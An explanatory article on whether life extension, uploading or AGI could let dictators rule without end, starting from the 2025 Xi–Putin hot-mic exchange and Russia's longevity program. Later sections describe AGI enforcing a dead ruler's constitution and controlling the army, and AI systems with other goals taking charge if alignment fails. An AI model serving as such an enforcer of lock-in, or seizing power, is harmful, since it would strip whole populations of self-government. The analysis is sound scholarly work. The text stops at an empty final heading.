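# Life extension and dictators: would rulers who do not age rule without end?

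## The Beijing conversation of September 2025 and Russia's longevity program

Life extension means medical treatment that slows, stops or reverses aging so that people live well beyond present lifespans. Nobody has such a treatment yet, but it would give dictators who stay in power until they die more years in office, and some writers on the long-term future worry that it could let one of them rule without end. On September 3, 2025, a live broadcast from Beijing picked up China's leader, Xi Jinping, and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, talking about organ transplants, living to 150 and immortality.

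### What the microphones picked up

The two men, both 72, were walking along a red carpet toward the viewing platform on Tiananmen Gate to watch a military parade for the 80th anniversary of the end of World War II. North Korea's Kim Jong Un walked with them, at the head of more than two dozen foreign leaders. China's state broadcaster, CCTV, carried the scene live and shared the feed with foreign news agencies.

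Xi spoke first. Only scraps of his Chinese are audible ("these days", "70 years old"), but an interpreter said in Russian that it used to be rare to live past 70, and now people say that at 70 one is still a child. The first half of the remark comes from a Tang dynasty poem, according to AFP's *Open mic caught Xi, Putin discussing immortality* (2025). Putin answered with gestures, and his own words are inaudible, but an interpreter's Chinese version of them can be heard. The BBC's *Hot mic catches Xi and Putin discussing organ transplants and immortality* translates this version as saying that advances in biotechnology mean "human organs can be continuously transplanted", so that people live "younger and younger" and even achieve immortality. The Associated Press report in Arab News' *Xi and Putin heard on hot mic* (2025) also includes the qualifiers "in a few decades" and "perhaps".

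The line about 150 years has caused more confusion. The recording suggests that Xi said it, but some later headlines attribute it to Putin, including Meduza's *Vladimir Putin has talked about living to 150* (2026). In the Reuters report that ran as Oman Observer's *Hot mic picks up Putin and Xi discussing organ transplants and immortality* (2025), Xi replies that some people predict lifespans of 150 within this century. AFP also attributes the line to Xi, as does Bloomberg, whose version appears in Meduza's *Hot mic catches Putin and Xi discussing immortality and organ transplants*. The camera had cut to a wide shot by then, and AP's reporters heard a voice like Xi's begin the sentence, then a gap, then someone finishing it much more quietly. They could not tell whether the second voice was also his, and they heard the Russian interpreter say 100, not 150. Xi is still the best guess, because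 the two halves of the sentence follow naturally in Chinese and Putin said afterward that Xi had brought the subject up.

News organizations also disagree about the interpreters. Reuters attributes the Chinese version of Putin's remark to Putin's interpreter and Bloomberg to Xi's, while AFP heard a single Chinese interpreter working in both directions. The disagreement doesn't affect which leader said what, but the word "immortality" reached the public through an interpreter whom the press never firmly identified.

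Putin confirmed the conversation at a news conference later that day. According to the Belarusian news site Charter 97 (2025), a journalist asked whether he really believed that people could live to 150. Putin replied that the Chinese chairman had talked about it, that the late Italian prime minister Silvio Berlusconi had been keen on the topic, and that modern medicine, including organ replacement, gives people reason to hope for a longer active life. His reported answer did not mention immortality.

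Two days after the parade, CCTV withdrew Reuters' permission to use the footage. CCTV's lawyer wrote that the agency's editing had produced "a clear misrepresentation of the facts", according to The Intercept's *China Didn’t Want You to See This Video of Xi and Putin* (2025). Reuters, which had sent its four-minute edit to more than 1,000 media clients, issued a "kill" order telling them to stop using it and deleted a 38-second captioned clip from its social media accounts. It did not change the text of its story and said it stood by its accuracy. It said it had withdrawn the video only because it no longer had the right to publish it. The Intercept noted that Reuters' parent company sells legal and trade products in China and asked whether this had played a part, but got no specific answer.

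The withdrawal did little to hide the conversation. A Reuters podcast with a short audio clip stayed up, as did Bloomberg's version of the video, which the Russian state-funded outlet RT had reposted. CCTV's own upload has an announcer and music over the crucial seconds. Lingua Sinica's *A Short-Lived Longevity Chat* describes the episode as a case of China restraining foreign coverage after the fact. The published part of CCTV's letter identifies no particular error to support the charge of misrepresentation, and Putin had already confirmed the substance of the conversation.

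Writers have since put the exchange to different uses. New Lines Magazine opened an essay with it on Nikolai Fyodorov, a Russian thinker with theories of eternal life. Bojan Pancevski of The Wall Street Journal, in an article that To Vima carried in May 2026, argued that Putin had in effect been describing a Russian state research program. A New York Times Magazine essay of April 2026, excerpted in NextDraft's *Elixer of Life*, comes closest to the worry about endless rule. It sets the two men's "apparent shared desire for immortality" beside the growing concentration of power in the hands of a few authoritarian leaders and technology billionaires. The exchange is weak evidence for that worry, since it was less than a minute of small talk about what medicine might do for people in general, and neither man mentioned staying in office. The way each has arranged his hold on power is better evidence.

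### Rulers without successors

Putin's Russia is a standard example of a personalist regime, a dictatorship in which one person holds power without effective constraint from a party, army or royal family. In 2020 Putin engineered a constitutional change that allows him to rule until 2036, when he would be 83. China is harder to classify, because Xi governs through a Communist Party whose previous two leaders, Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, each gave up power after about ten years. But Xi abolished the presidential term limit in 2018 and began a third term in 2023. Troianovski and Buckley observed in *In a hot mic moment, Xi and Putin muse about organ transplants*, written for The New York Times, that he has also avoided any hint that he has chosen a successor.

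Personalist rulers often avoid naming an heir because it is safer for them to leave the succession uncertain, at least while they are healthy. Officials obey a ruler partly because they expect him to be there later to reward or punish them. Once he names an heir, ambitious officials have a reason to court the heir instead. The heir also has a reason to hasten the ruler's exit, since he will then take over.

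If nobody has an agreed claim to follow a ruler, his lieutenants may fight over the job when his rule ends, and the winner may drop his policies. The succession problem is this risk to a regime, and to its ruler's aims, when power has to pass to someone else. A ruler can postpone the problem for decades, but his death in office forces it on the regime. Death in office means leaving power by natural death rather than through overthrow, resignation or a lost election. Regime survival means that the same group stays in power under the same basic rules, whether or not the leader changes. A regime can survive its ruler's death and still abandon much of what he wanted.

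Life extension would let a ruler postpone the problem for longer, perhaps much longer. That is where value lock-in comes in: a state in which one set of values governs a society and is very unlikely to be replaced for a very long time. Even a loyal successor brings some values of his own, so a country whose ruler never needs replacing loses one of its regular occasions for change. (Mind uploading, which means running a working copy of a particular person's brain on a computer, would in theory have the same effect.)

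Vladimir Khavinson, a scientist whom Russian media nicknamed "Putin's gerontologist", promoted anti-aging treatments made from calf tissue and received one of Russia's highest state awards from Putin. He said in interviews that he wanted to prolong Putin's life because the president's departure would throw Russia into crisis, Pancevski writes in To Vima. Khavinson died in 2024, at 77.

### "New Health Preservation Technologies"

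Putin announced Russia's longevity program on February 14, 2024, a year and a half before the Beijing parade. The fullest account of its origins is *Who wants to live forever?* (2024), an investigation by the exiled Russian outlet Meduza and Systema, the Russian investigative unit of the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL. In May 2024 Deputy Prime Minister Tatyana Golikova presented the details, including technology to prevent cell aging, and officials forecast that the program would save 175,000 lives by 2030. In early June the Health Ministry asked research institutes for proposals on cell aging, cognitive decline, the aging immune system and bioprinting (the printing of living tissue). The hurry startled the recipients. One doctor said that national projects normally follow a series of specialist meetings and some public discussion, but this letter seemed to have arrived the day after its own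 deadline. A Moscow researcher took the request to mean "just give us something".

Three anonymous sources told Meduza that the push had probably come from Mikhail Kovalchuk, a physicist and close friend of Putin who heads the Kurchatov Institute, a nuclear research center. One of them, who is close to the Kremlin, described him as "obsessed with immortality". Kovalchuk is more guarded in public. He has told Russian media that immortality is difficult to discuss, but that "the ability to repair man will undoubtedly increase".

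Kovalchuk also oversees a state genetics program that employs Maria Vorontsova, an endocrinologist. Some outlets call her Putin's eldest daughter and others his alleged daughter. Pancevski names her and Kovalchuk as the two leaders of the longevity effort. She heads a medical research and teaching institute at Moscow State University, according to *У РФ панічно шукають "ключ" безсмертя для Путіна* (2026), on the Ukrainian site InternetUA.

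*Национальный проект «Новые технологии сбережения здоровья»*, a Russian-language summary from the National Library of the Chuvash Republic, lists five projects within the program, only one of which centers on longevity. That project is supposed to introduce five technologies against cell aging and seven cell-based products. The other four cover the management of medical research, new drugs and devices, biomedical and cognitive technologies (including bioprinting), and domestic manufacturing. Several of the main targets for 2030 resemble industrial policy for a country under sanctions. Russian firms are to supply 40% of the medical devices on the market and make 80% of strategically important drugs from start to finish.

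Pancevski calls the program a $26 billion longevity initiative, and The Moscow Times' *Russia Develops ‘Anti-Aging Vaccine’ Targeting Cellular Aging* (2026) gives a budget of more than 2 trillion rubles ($26.4 billion). The newspaper links that sum to a February 2025 article in the Russian daily Vedomosti about new health projects, so it may cover more than this program. Even if it doesn't, much of the money must be for the program's other four components. Skuratov's *«Еліксир довголіття» для Путіна* (2026), on another Ukrainian site, gives a far smaller figure of almost 18 billion rubles for the program in Russia's 2027–2029 budget plan, or roughly $240 million at the same exchange rate. Skuratov names no source for it, and nobody has reconciled the two figures.

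Reporters have found only modest amounts of money specifically for aging research. The Russian Science Foundation backed 43 projects on aging in 2021–2025, up from seven in the previous five years, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Boosts Funding for Aging and Longevity Research as Putin Ponders Immortality* (2025). Its main grants run from 4 million to 7 million rubles a year, or $47,000 to $83,000. The Russian state is spending more on longevity than it used to, but the $26 billion figure doesn't reliably show how much.

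The program may be meant to serve both the public and Putin. It has a clear public-health rationale, since Russian men live to about 67 or 68 on average. Skeptics answer that such short lives make the program's emphasis strange. A pharmaceutical industry source told Meduza that conditions like sarcopenia, the loss of muscle with age, matter most in countries where people reach old age, and that many Russians die before they can draw a pension. A hospital source called the program "the whims of an aging Politburo". There is a precedent for that reading in the 1930s, when Stalin praised the physician Oleksandr Bogomolets, who later died at 65, for research claiming that people could live to 150. Any health ministry would want drug factories and clinical trials, but the prominence of cell aging and printed organs probably owes something to the interests of Putin's circle. The evidence for a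 personal motive comes mainly from anonymous sources and people who have left Russia, and none of this reporting shows Putin receiving a treatment that the program developed.

### Results so far

In May 2025 Golikova said scientists expected that in 2028–2030 they would start using medicines that rejuvenate aging cells, according to Interfax's *Russian scientists plan to start using medications to rejuvenate aging cells* (2025). On April 23, 2026, the deputy science minister, Denis Sekirinsky, described a planned gene therapy to block RAGE, a receptor that he said triggers aging in a cell when activated. Officials have called the therapy a "vaccine against aging". A second planned gene therapy is meant to treat sarcopenia, according to GxP News' *Russia unveils two gene therapy candidates to reverse cellular aging* (2026). Sekirinsky reported no trial results for either therapy.

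Russian state scientists hope to replace human organs with bioprinted ones by 2030, and they have discussed a similar date for growing human organs inside mini-pigs. So far, they claim to have printed human cartilage and a mouse thyroid gland. In December 2023, surgeons at a Moscow military hospital also used a bioprinter to put "skin" directly onto a patient's wound. Printing a kidney or a liver would be much harder than any of these.

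In November 2026, the Kurchatov Institute and a Moscow surgery center said they had created a bank of blood samples from long-lived primates. Kovalchuk said the institute keeps more than 7,000 monkeys of 22 species, and that its scientists are examining the blood vessels, brains and other organs of animals aged 18 to over 30. He described this work as groundwork for extending human lifespan, Meduza reported. This is basic research, and a treatment would be many years off.

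Pancevski found that the work has produced little peer-reviewed research in major international journals. Alexander Ostrovskiy, who founded Russia's leading bioprinting laboratory, told him that without publications "there are no real results", and that the scientists are probably telling Putin what he wants to hear to get funding. Ostrovskiy is not a neutral witness, since he left Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine and sold his company, reportedly under pressure. But anyone can check whether papers exist, and the Kremlin told the Journal only that the state supports a range of projects and that many institutions take part.

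### Why new organs would not stop aging

According to the interpreter, Putin suggested that a person could keep replacing worn organs with new ones. Semafor's *Putin, Xi discuss immortality in hot-mic moment* (2025) noted that aging happens throughout the body at once. Even if the printed organs arrive on schedule, a patient who receives a new liver will have arteries, muscles, bones and an immune system as old as before. Each operation is also dangerous for an old person, and recipients of donor organs normally take drugs that suppress the immune system, which raises their risk of infection and cancer. Troianovski and Buckley found no evidence that replacing organs one by one can extend life.

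The brain is the hardest problem in organ replacement because it also ages and has no substitute. A ruler with a new heart and new kidneys could still develop dementia. Surgeons can replace a heart without changing who the patient is, but memories, judgment and personality depend on the patient's own brain, so a patient given another brain would in effect be a different person.

Outside Russia, surgeons have transplanted organs from gene-edited pigs into a small number of patients since 2022, to relieve the shortage of donor organs for people who would otherwise die. When Pattillo (2025) surveyed the field for National Geographic in the week of the parade, pig organs, printed organs and organs grown from stem cells were not yet in large-scale use. Longevity scientists doubted that replacing every organ could let anyone live forever.

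Drugs and gene therapies that act on aging itself look more relevant, because in principle they could reach the whole body, including the brain, but they are at an early stage. Scientists can already return skin cells in a dish to a younger state, a technique called reprogramming, and the next step is to do it in a living person. *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (Max, 2026) reports that in April 2026 an ophthalmologist in Glendale, California, injected a reprogramming treatment called ER-100 into the left eye of a man with advanced glaucoma, in a trial under the US Food and Drug Administration. If the treatment works, it will show that reprogramming can help one tissue in one disease. Using it on a whole body would take many more trials.

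## The argument that technology could remove death as a limit on rule

Printed organs and eye injections are a long way from stopping a ruler from aging, but the worry about endless rule applies to any future technology that could keep a dictator from dying of old age or let something else rule in his place. The strongest form of the argument has five steps.

1. Every ruler dies, however well he protects himself against coups, revolts and wars.
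2. Whoever follows him wants somewhat different things. The economist Bryan Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, treats this as the main source of change in the longest-lasting totalitarian regimes.
3. The regime's values and policies therefore drift. Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, adds that over very long periods there are a great many handovers, each with its own changes.
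4. A ruler who does not die need not hand over. The philosopher William MacAskill develops this point in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025).
5. If the ruler also controls the other threats to his rule, his values can persist indefinitely. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, supply most of the case for this.

Few people would dispute that rulers die and that successors differ, though they disagree about how much difference a death makes. But ending old age would remove only one of the things that can force a ruler out. The argument therefore depends mostly on its last step, which holds only if foreign armies, ambitious generals, popular revolt and the ruler's own changes of mind do not end the rule either.

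### Caplan on succession

Caplan's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, is about totalitarianism, a kind of dictatorship in which the state demands complete obedience in nearly every part of life. In extracts posted on Econlib (2005), Caplan begins with the good news that the main totalitarian regimes did not last very long. Foreign armies destroyed Hitler's regime within thirteen years. The Soviet and Chinese regimes lasted longer but eased their grip after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan argues that if these outcomes were luck, a future regime could learn from them and last much longer.

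In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6*, Caplan argues that successors would be milder because revolutions select for "bloodthirsty risk-taking true believers", while later leaders are not selected this way. He thinks a country's prospects are bleak until the whole founding generation has died. Later leaders can also see that people in freer countries are richer and happier, which weakens their faith in the system. A regime could shut its future leaders off from the outside world, but it would then fall dangerously behind its rivals, a problem Caplan calls the totalitarian dilemma.

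Caplan argues that two developments could make totalitarian rule more stable. A world government would leave no freer country to envy or fear, and some technologies would make succession easier or unnecessary. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, summarizes his chapter and lists longer-lived leaders alongside better surveillance and techniques for controlling how citizens behave. Life extension is one of several stabilizing technologies in Caplan's account, and he gives more attention to world government.

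Caplan wrote on Econlib (2010) that if Stalin had been in Mikhail Gorbachev's place in the 1980s, Stalin would have murdered a few million people and would still be in power. Caplan has also put the chance that an immortal Stalin would still be ruling Russia at 80%, according to 80,000 Hours (2018). Stalin died in 1953, so to have an 80% chance of surviving another 65 years of plots, wars and economic trouble, he would need a yearly risk of losing power of only about one in 290. The Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg disagrees with Caplan and has estimated that the average dictator would gain only about four years if aging disappeared.

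The 2010 post also cites North Korea's Kim Jong Il as a ruler ruthless enough to stay in power. He died the following year, and his son, Kim Jong Un, took over. Passing power within a family is a much older answer to the succession problem than life extension, and in this case it has kept the regime in place.

Caplan doesn't think lasting totalitarianism is likely. On Econlib (2008), he quoted the chapter's estimate of a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. He added that he had never lost a night's sleep over it. 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism* puts the risk below 1% over roughly the next century. Both figures are guesses, and they are hard to compare because they cover different periods.

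### From a long life to lock-in

Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, asks why no emperor or dictator has managed to keep a society unchanged forever, though many would have liked to. He lists aging and death first among the reasons. He also notes that generations replace one another, governments can't see or control everything, droughts and shortages upset their plans, and many leaders want to improve things. Karnofsky thinks advanced technology could weaken all of these sources of change. He is much less sure that it could end competition between societies, and he describes his whole treatment of lock-in as underdeveloped.

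Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make a more detailed case. They assume the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. They list aging and death among the things that have destabilized states in the past, along with foreign intervention, internal rebellion, and new technologies that favor new values. They cite both Caplan's view and Sandberg's estimate, and call the size of aging's effect unclear. But they argue that the effect may not matter in future, because medicine could end human aging and AGI systems would not age.

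Proponents of this argument discuss whether technology could remove death as a limit on rule, but say little about whether anyone would use it that way. They are most confident that a society could keep its values fixed for millions of years if it stayed on Earth and was willing to give up economic growth and new technology, because the rulers of an unchanging society would have few reasons to change their minds. They are less sure that a society could do this while it kept learning.

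MacAskill treats immortality as one of several ways rulers could make their regimes last. They might also set up institutions run by AGI, design the next generation to share their values, or alter their own minds so that they never stop holding a belief. But he argues that immortality also changes what rulers want. A dictator who expects to die at 85 has reason to secure his regime for centuries only if he cares what happens after his death, while one who expects to live for centuries would do it out of self-interest.

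A ruler would not need all the technologies at the start. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders who are secure for 10 years use them to become secure for another 20, then use those 20 to gain 40. On this reasoning, even a modest life-extending drug could matter if it kept a ruler alive until something better came along. But the ruler would have to succeed at every stage. With a 90% chance at each stage, he would have less than even odds of getting through seven. MacAskill's argument therefore works only if the ruler's position becomes safer with each stage.

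### A ruler whom medicine keeps alive

Medicine has one great political advantage over the other routes because the same man stays in office, and nobody has to decide whether he is still the ruler. But he still has only one body, so he could die in a plane crash or be killed by a bodyguard. His generals could also depose him at 150, just as they could at 70.

Even Caplan's 80% figure doesn't imply endless rule. If an ageless Stalin faced a one-in-290 risk every year, he would have only about a 3% chance of lasting a thousand years. He might reduce the risk with better surveillance or more loyal security forces, but that reduction would not come from life extension.

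A ruler who does not age might also change. The longevity researcher Aubrey de Grey has answered fears of immortal tyrants with the proverb "better the devil you know", arguing that Russia would have been better off keeping Lenin than getting Stalin. A critic of de Grey in The New Atlantis doubts that an immortal tyrant's character would stay the same, and expects absolute power to make him worse. If the critic is right, the tyrant's subjects would have endless rule without value lock-in, because his aims would change. That might be no better for them, but it is a different outcome from the one in the five-step argument.

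### An uploaded ruler

Mind uploading would end a ruler's dependence on one body, because he would be software that his staff could copy and restart. MacAskill imagines that Stalin had uploaded himself in the 1950s, or trained an AGI to imitate him closely, and then filled every post in the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. MacAskill thinks such a regime could last indefinitely if no outsiders interfered.

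The technical part of preserving a mind is the easiest to defend. Computers make small errors, such as turning a 1 into a 0, and the simplest protection is to keep several copies of the data and use the majority value for each bit. If each copy of a bit independently has a probability *p* of going wrong between checks, the majority of three copies is wrong only if at least two fail, which has a probability of 3*p*² − 2*p*³. If *p* is one in a thousand, that is about three in a million, and with five copies it is about one in a hundred million. At each check the system overwrites any copy that disagrees with the majority, so the errors don't build up.

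More efficient codes do the same job with much less storage. Finnveden and colleagues explain that a similar method protects a running program. Several machines perform each step, and the most common answer is used in the next step. This increases the number of operations from *w* to a number proportional to *w* log *w*, which is manageable even for very long computations.

This assumes that copies fail independently, but a fire in a data center would destroy every copy in the building. The regime would therefore keep copies in many parts of the world and replace any that it lost. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate campaign could then destroy them all.

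Officials could also consult a stored emulation of a founder's mind about new problems. Writing records only a little of what a person thinks, so nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about technologies they never heard of. To guard against bias in the briefing, officials could start several copies of the emulation, present the facts to each in a different order and see whether they agreed.

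In 2026, nobody can emulate a human brain. Scientists published the complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, in 2024, and a map of about a cubic millimeter of mouse visual cortex in 2025. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. A wiring diagram is also not enough, because a working emulation has to reproduce how strongly each connection acts and how it changes with experience. Both teams cut dead tissue into very thin slices and photographed them under electron microscopes, so with present methods a ruler would have to die before anyone could copy him. Finnveden and colleagues expect AGI to arrive before brain emulation, and think emulation could plausibly follow soon afterward.

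That gap between the ruler's death and the copy's first orders would be dangerous for the regime. Once his body was dead, officials could no longer count on him to reward or punish them later, and each would have to guess whether the others would obey a program. The copy would rule only if they all expected one another to obey it. A rival could say that the copy was a fake or that technicians had tampered with it, and most people would have no way to check. Even if the copy were more like the old ruler than any son could be, it would still need other people to accept it as his successor.

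A digital dictator would still be vulnerable to technicians. Karnofsky notes that whoever controls the server on which digital people live can monitor and control everything about them. He is writing about the subjects of a digital state, but the same would be true of its dictator. A system administrator could pause him, edit him or replace him with an older version of himself. He would be safe only if he, or machines loyal to him, controlled the hardware.

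Copies could also turn against one another. Finnveden and colleagues point out that people's goals are partly about themselves, so each copy of a person would pursue its own happiness and presumably its own power. This is a serious difficulty for MacAskill's Politburo of Stalins, since the real Stalin had many of his closest colleagues killed, and each copy would know that the others were capable of the same. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that engineers might modify the emulations to care more about the common goal, or that strong institutions might restrain them. But modifying the copies would make them less like Stalin, which would undermine the reason for copying him.

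Error correction would not stop value drift, the gradual change in what a mind cares about, because a mind that changes its view after hearing a good argument is working properly. Finnveden and colleagues list the usual causes in humans: hunger and other physical conditions, aging, social pressure, and new information or arguments. An upload could escape hunger and aging but would still encounter other minds and new facts.

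A regime could reset the ruler to an earlier state, or have less-experienced copies check the decisions of more-experienced ones. It could also forbid the study of unsettling ideas or stop technological progress altogether. Each of these measures has drawbacks. A ruler who regularly forgets everything can't follow a war or a long negotiation, but he will change if he keeps his memories. If the regime reset its founder very often, he would function more as a fixed constitution than as a ruler.

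### AGI that carries out a dead ruler's wishes

A regime may not need its founder's mind to keep following his instructions. A dictator could give an AGI control of the army, the police and the surveillance system and tell it to keep pursuing his goals after his death, as 80,000 Hours describes. Delaying life extension, as some people have proposed, would not prevent this kind of rule.

In the Forethought paper, MacAskill describes how a ruler could use AGI to preserve his regime. The ruler writes a constitution, which can be very complicated, and has engineers build an AGI whose goal is to enforce it. He gives this AGI power over the military and police, or builds military and police robots that obey the same constitution. Engineers store copies of the AGI in many places. The regime periodically reloads the original, which has learned nothing since the founding, to check whether the working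 versions have strayed from that goal. MacAskill compares this to a US Supreme Court that could call up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton.

This route deals with coups as well as succession. Past dictators needed soldiers and officials, who could desert them, and AGI could do those jobs instead. However, nobody yet knows how to make an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend, which is known as the alignment problem. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a dictator would need to solve only a fairly easy version of it, because human-level systems would be enough and a regime without serious rivals could use slow, expensive methods of testing. If alignment fails altogether, they expect AI systems with other goals to end up in charge, which would not preserve the dictator's values.

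The ruler might also be unwilling, since an AGI in command of the army would be a very powerful heir. A well-built one would have no ambitions, but the ruler would have to trust the engineers' assurance that they had built it well. He could delay the transfer until his death, but his officials might then not carry it out. Because he would gain nothing for himself, this route would attract a ruler with a cause, or one who worried about his legacy, much more than one who just enjoyed being in charge.

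### Hanson's doubts about lasting lock-in

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that MacAskill and others make too much of immortality. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he argues that immortality is nowhere near enough to let anyone take over the world or keep values fixed, because many immortals could compete without any of them winning. He gives the example of bacteria, which compete constantly and which, until recently, people thought were individually immortal.

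Things that don't age can still change. Firms, clubs, cities and nations have no natural lifespan, yet their values often shift a great deal. Software has no natural lifespan either, but it "consistently rots", as Hanson puts it. He thinks MacAskill's case depends on one AI system getting far ahead of all others, a scenario he has long doubted. He adds that even a power that held the whole Earth would have to compete with alien civilizations in roughly a billion years.

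The point about aliens matters only if lock-in has to last forever, and a regime that lasted a million years would be bad enough. Finnveden and colleagues make an exception for aliens anyway. Their proposals for resetting and cross-checking AI systems are the best available answer to the point about changing values. Unlike a nation, an institution made of software could restore its founding generation from a backup or test each new official against it. But these are only proposals, and Finnveden and colleagues admit that they can't identify and exclude every source of drift.

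The objection from competition is harder to answer. Replying to an earlier critique by Hanson, Karnofsky suggested several ways competition might end. The first country to automate scientific research could gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead. The major powers might divide up space and agree to leave one another alone, or settlements in space might be much easier to defend than to attack. Karnofsky says only that these things might happen. If none of them does, he expects the most ambitious and aggressive beings to win eventually, and a dictator's original values would survive only if they happened to help him compete. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's short summary of his paper, raised the same problem by asking whether immortals with conflicting values would bring natural selection back.

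MacAskill's 2025 paper relaxes one of the assumptions that Hanson attacked. A single country could use AGI to lock in its own regime without conquering the world, and the regime could last indefinitely if the country kept a stable share of world power and its defenses held.

In his book, MacAskill favors some central limits on competition, so that humanity has time to reflect before any values become permanent. Hanson also warns in reply that a body strong enough to impose such limits could lock in its own values. Caplan similarly worries that a world government set up to prevent catastrophes could turn totalitarian.

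Hanson is right that a long life would not be enough for a dictator to rule without end. The replies to him rely on loyal AI and on rivals who can't or won't attack, and a ruler who had both could have the machines carry out his instructions after he died. Life extension would make more difference to a dictator who still depended on human supporters. How much more depends on how often dictators lose power because of old age rather than because of their supporters.

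## How much longer dictators would rule without aging

### Sandberg's four extra years

Sandberg estimated that the average dictator would gain only about four years in power without aging (Wiblin and Harris, 2018, *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*, podcast). He used political scientists' records of when national leaders took and lost power, and their scores of how authoritarian each leader was, to estimate how age changes a ruler's chance of losing power. He then modeled a world in which dictators don't age. He said their average time in office, now about 12 years or more, would rise by about a third.

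His method was a Cox proportional hazards model. The hazard is the chance that a ruler still in office loses power in a given year, whatever the cause. With age as the only characteristic, the model is:

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × e^(*b* × age)

The baseline, *h*₀(*t*), depends only on how many years the ruler has been in office and can take any shape. The second part scales it up or down according to his age. To estimate *b*, an analyst takes each ruler who fell and compares his age with the ages of all the other rulers when they had been in office just as long. If the rulers who fell tend to be older, *b* is positive. A *b* of 0.03 would mean that each extra year of age raises the hazard by about 3%. The analyst can then hold every ruler's age constant and recalculate how long each would last.

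According to Sandberg, a dictator's risk of losing power starts high because he has many enemies, and falls as he gets rid of them. Later it rises again, partly because of aging. But few dictators die at home in bed. Most are removed by the powerful people around them, who may get "fed up on waiting".

Sandberg doesn't seem to have published what he called "a little statistical model", so other researchers can't check which leaders he counted or how uncertain his four-year estimate is. Average time in power varies a lot with the choice of leaders. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2018), in *Political Loyalty and Leader Health*, found that leaders who depended on the smallest groups of supporters lasted only 5.2 years on average, less than half of Sandberg's figure. But their data support him on how dictators fall. About 13% of these leaders died in office, while 46% lost power through coups,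 revolts and other irregular means.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also warn against using a Cox model on democracies and dictatorships together. The model assumes that the baseline hazard has the same shape for all leaders, but a democratic leader's hazard stays fairly flat while an autocrat's falls steeply. Their own results on leaders' health were similar with a Cox model, so this may not have distorted Sandberg's estimate much.

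### What the numbers imply

This simplified example assumes that the hazard, a dictator's chance of leaving power in a given year, stays constant. The average time in power is then 1 divided by the hazard, so 12 years corresponds to a hazard of 8.3% and 16 years to 6.25%. If removing aging adds those four years, it lowers the hazard by a quarter, which means that aging was causing about a quarter of exits.

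If aging causes half of exits, removing it doubles a ruler's expected time left. A ruler with an 8% annual hazard would go to 4%, and from 12.5 expected years to 25. Even at 4% a year, though, fewer than 2% of rulers would last a century. To have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, a ruler would need an annual hazard of about 0.07%, or one in 1,400. Even Caplan's estimate for an ageless Stalin, one in 290, is about five times that high.

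In practice, autocrats get safer the longer they rule. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith estimated the risk that a leader loses power to domestic opponents, leaving out deaths in office. For leaders with the smallest groups of supporters, this risk roughly halves each time their years in office quadruple. If a ruler faced a 4% risk in his 20th year and the decline continued, he would have about a 10% chance of lasting another century and less than a one in 10,000 chance of lasting another thousand years.

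Even this may be an overestimate, because it assumes that a trend seen in a few decades of data would continue for centuries. Most of the decline is also in the risk of removal under the regime's own rules. After accounting for age and health, the risk from coups and revolutions stays roughly constant over an autocrat's time in office.

### Rulers who have already lasted 20 years

Most dictators lose power early, so an average for all of them mainly describes rulers who never grew old in office. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) looks at those who last, using a sample of 181 leaders of authoritarian regimes, excluding monarchies, who held power at some point between 1992 and 2019. Among personalist rulers who had lasted at least 20 years, 40% of exits were deaths in office. Among those who were also at least 65, the share was 50%.

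| Rulers | Died in office | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders with the smallest groups of supporters, any length of rule | 13% | Bueno de Mesquita and Smith |
| Authoritarian leaders in power 20 years or more | 31% | Kendall-Taylor and Frantz |
| Personalist rulers in power 20 years or more | 40% | Kendall-Taylor and Frantz |
| Personalist rulers in power 20 years or more, aged 65 or over | 50% | Kendall-Taylor and Frantz |

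Although the first row comes from a different database and period, the table clearly shows that the longer a dictator has already ruled, the more likely old age is to remove him. Protests ousted 20% of the long-ruling personalists and civil wars 13%. Coups removed 10% of all long-ruling authoritarian leaders, and an even smaller share of the personalists.

The older, entrenched personalists ruled for 36 years on average, so one who had just completed 20 years could expect at most about 16 more. If aging causes half of these rulers' exits from power, removing it would add at most another 16 years, four times Sandberg's figure. This is a rough calculation from a small number of rulers, but it is compatible with Sandberg's estimate, because life extension would do little for most dictators and much more for the few who are already secure.

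Counting deaths in office also understates the effect of aging. Hosni Mubarak was in his 80s when a revolution removed him in 2011, and many observers think his plan to pass power to his son Gamal had turned much of Egypt's elite against him. In Zimbabwe, the army ousted Robert Mugabe when he seemed to be preparing his wife, Grace, to succeed him. Both men would have had less need of an heir if they had not aged.

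Personalist rulers also have a strong reason to stay in power for any extra years they live. In *‘A very grim portrait’*, an interview with Lyutova, Frantz said that they make many enemies and are more likely than other autocrats to face exile, prison or death after losing power. She has also found that being at war does not change a long-ruling personalist's chance of dying in office.

In *The Case Against Eternal Life*, a 2025 conference paper, Nyrup found that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at around 55. Nyrup tested three explanations: medicine keeps dictators alive longer, they have become better at holding on to power, or they are older when they first take it. The first two fit the data better than the third.

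These two explanations reinforce each other, because ending aging would add more years to a dictator's rule when his other risks of leaving power are lower. Suppose that aging adds 2 percentage points to a ruler's yearly risk of leaving power and everything else adds 6. Ending aging would then extend his expected rule from 12.5 years to about 17. If he learns to handle his rivals and cuts the other 6 points to 2, ending aging would extend it from 25 years to 50.

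### The rare ruler who might last

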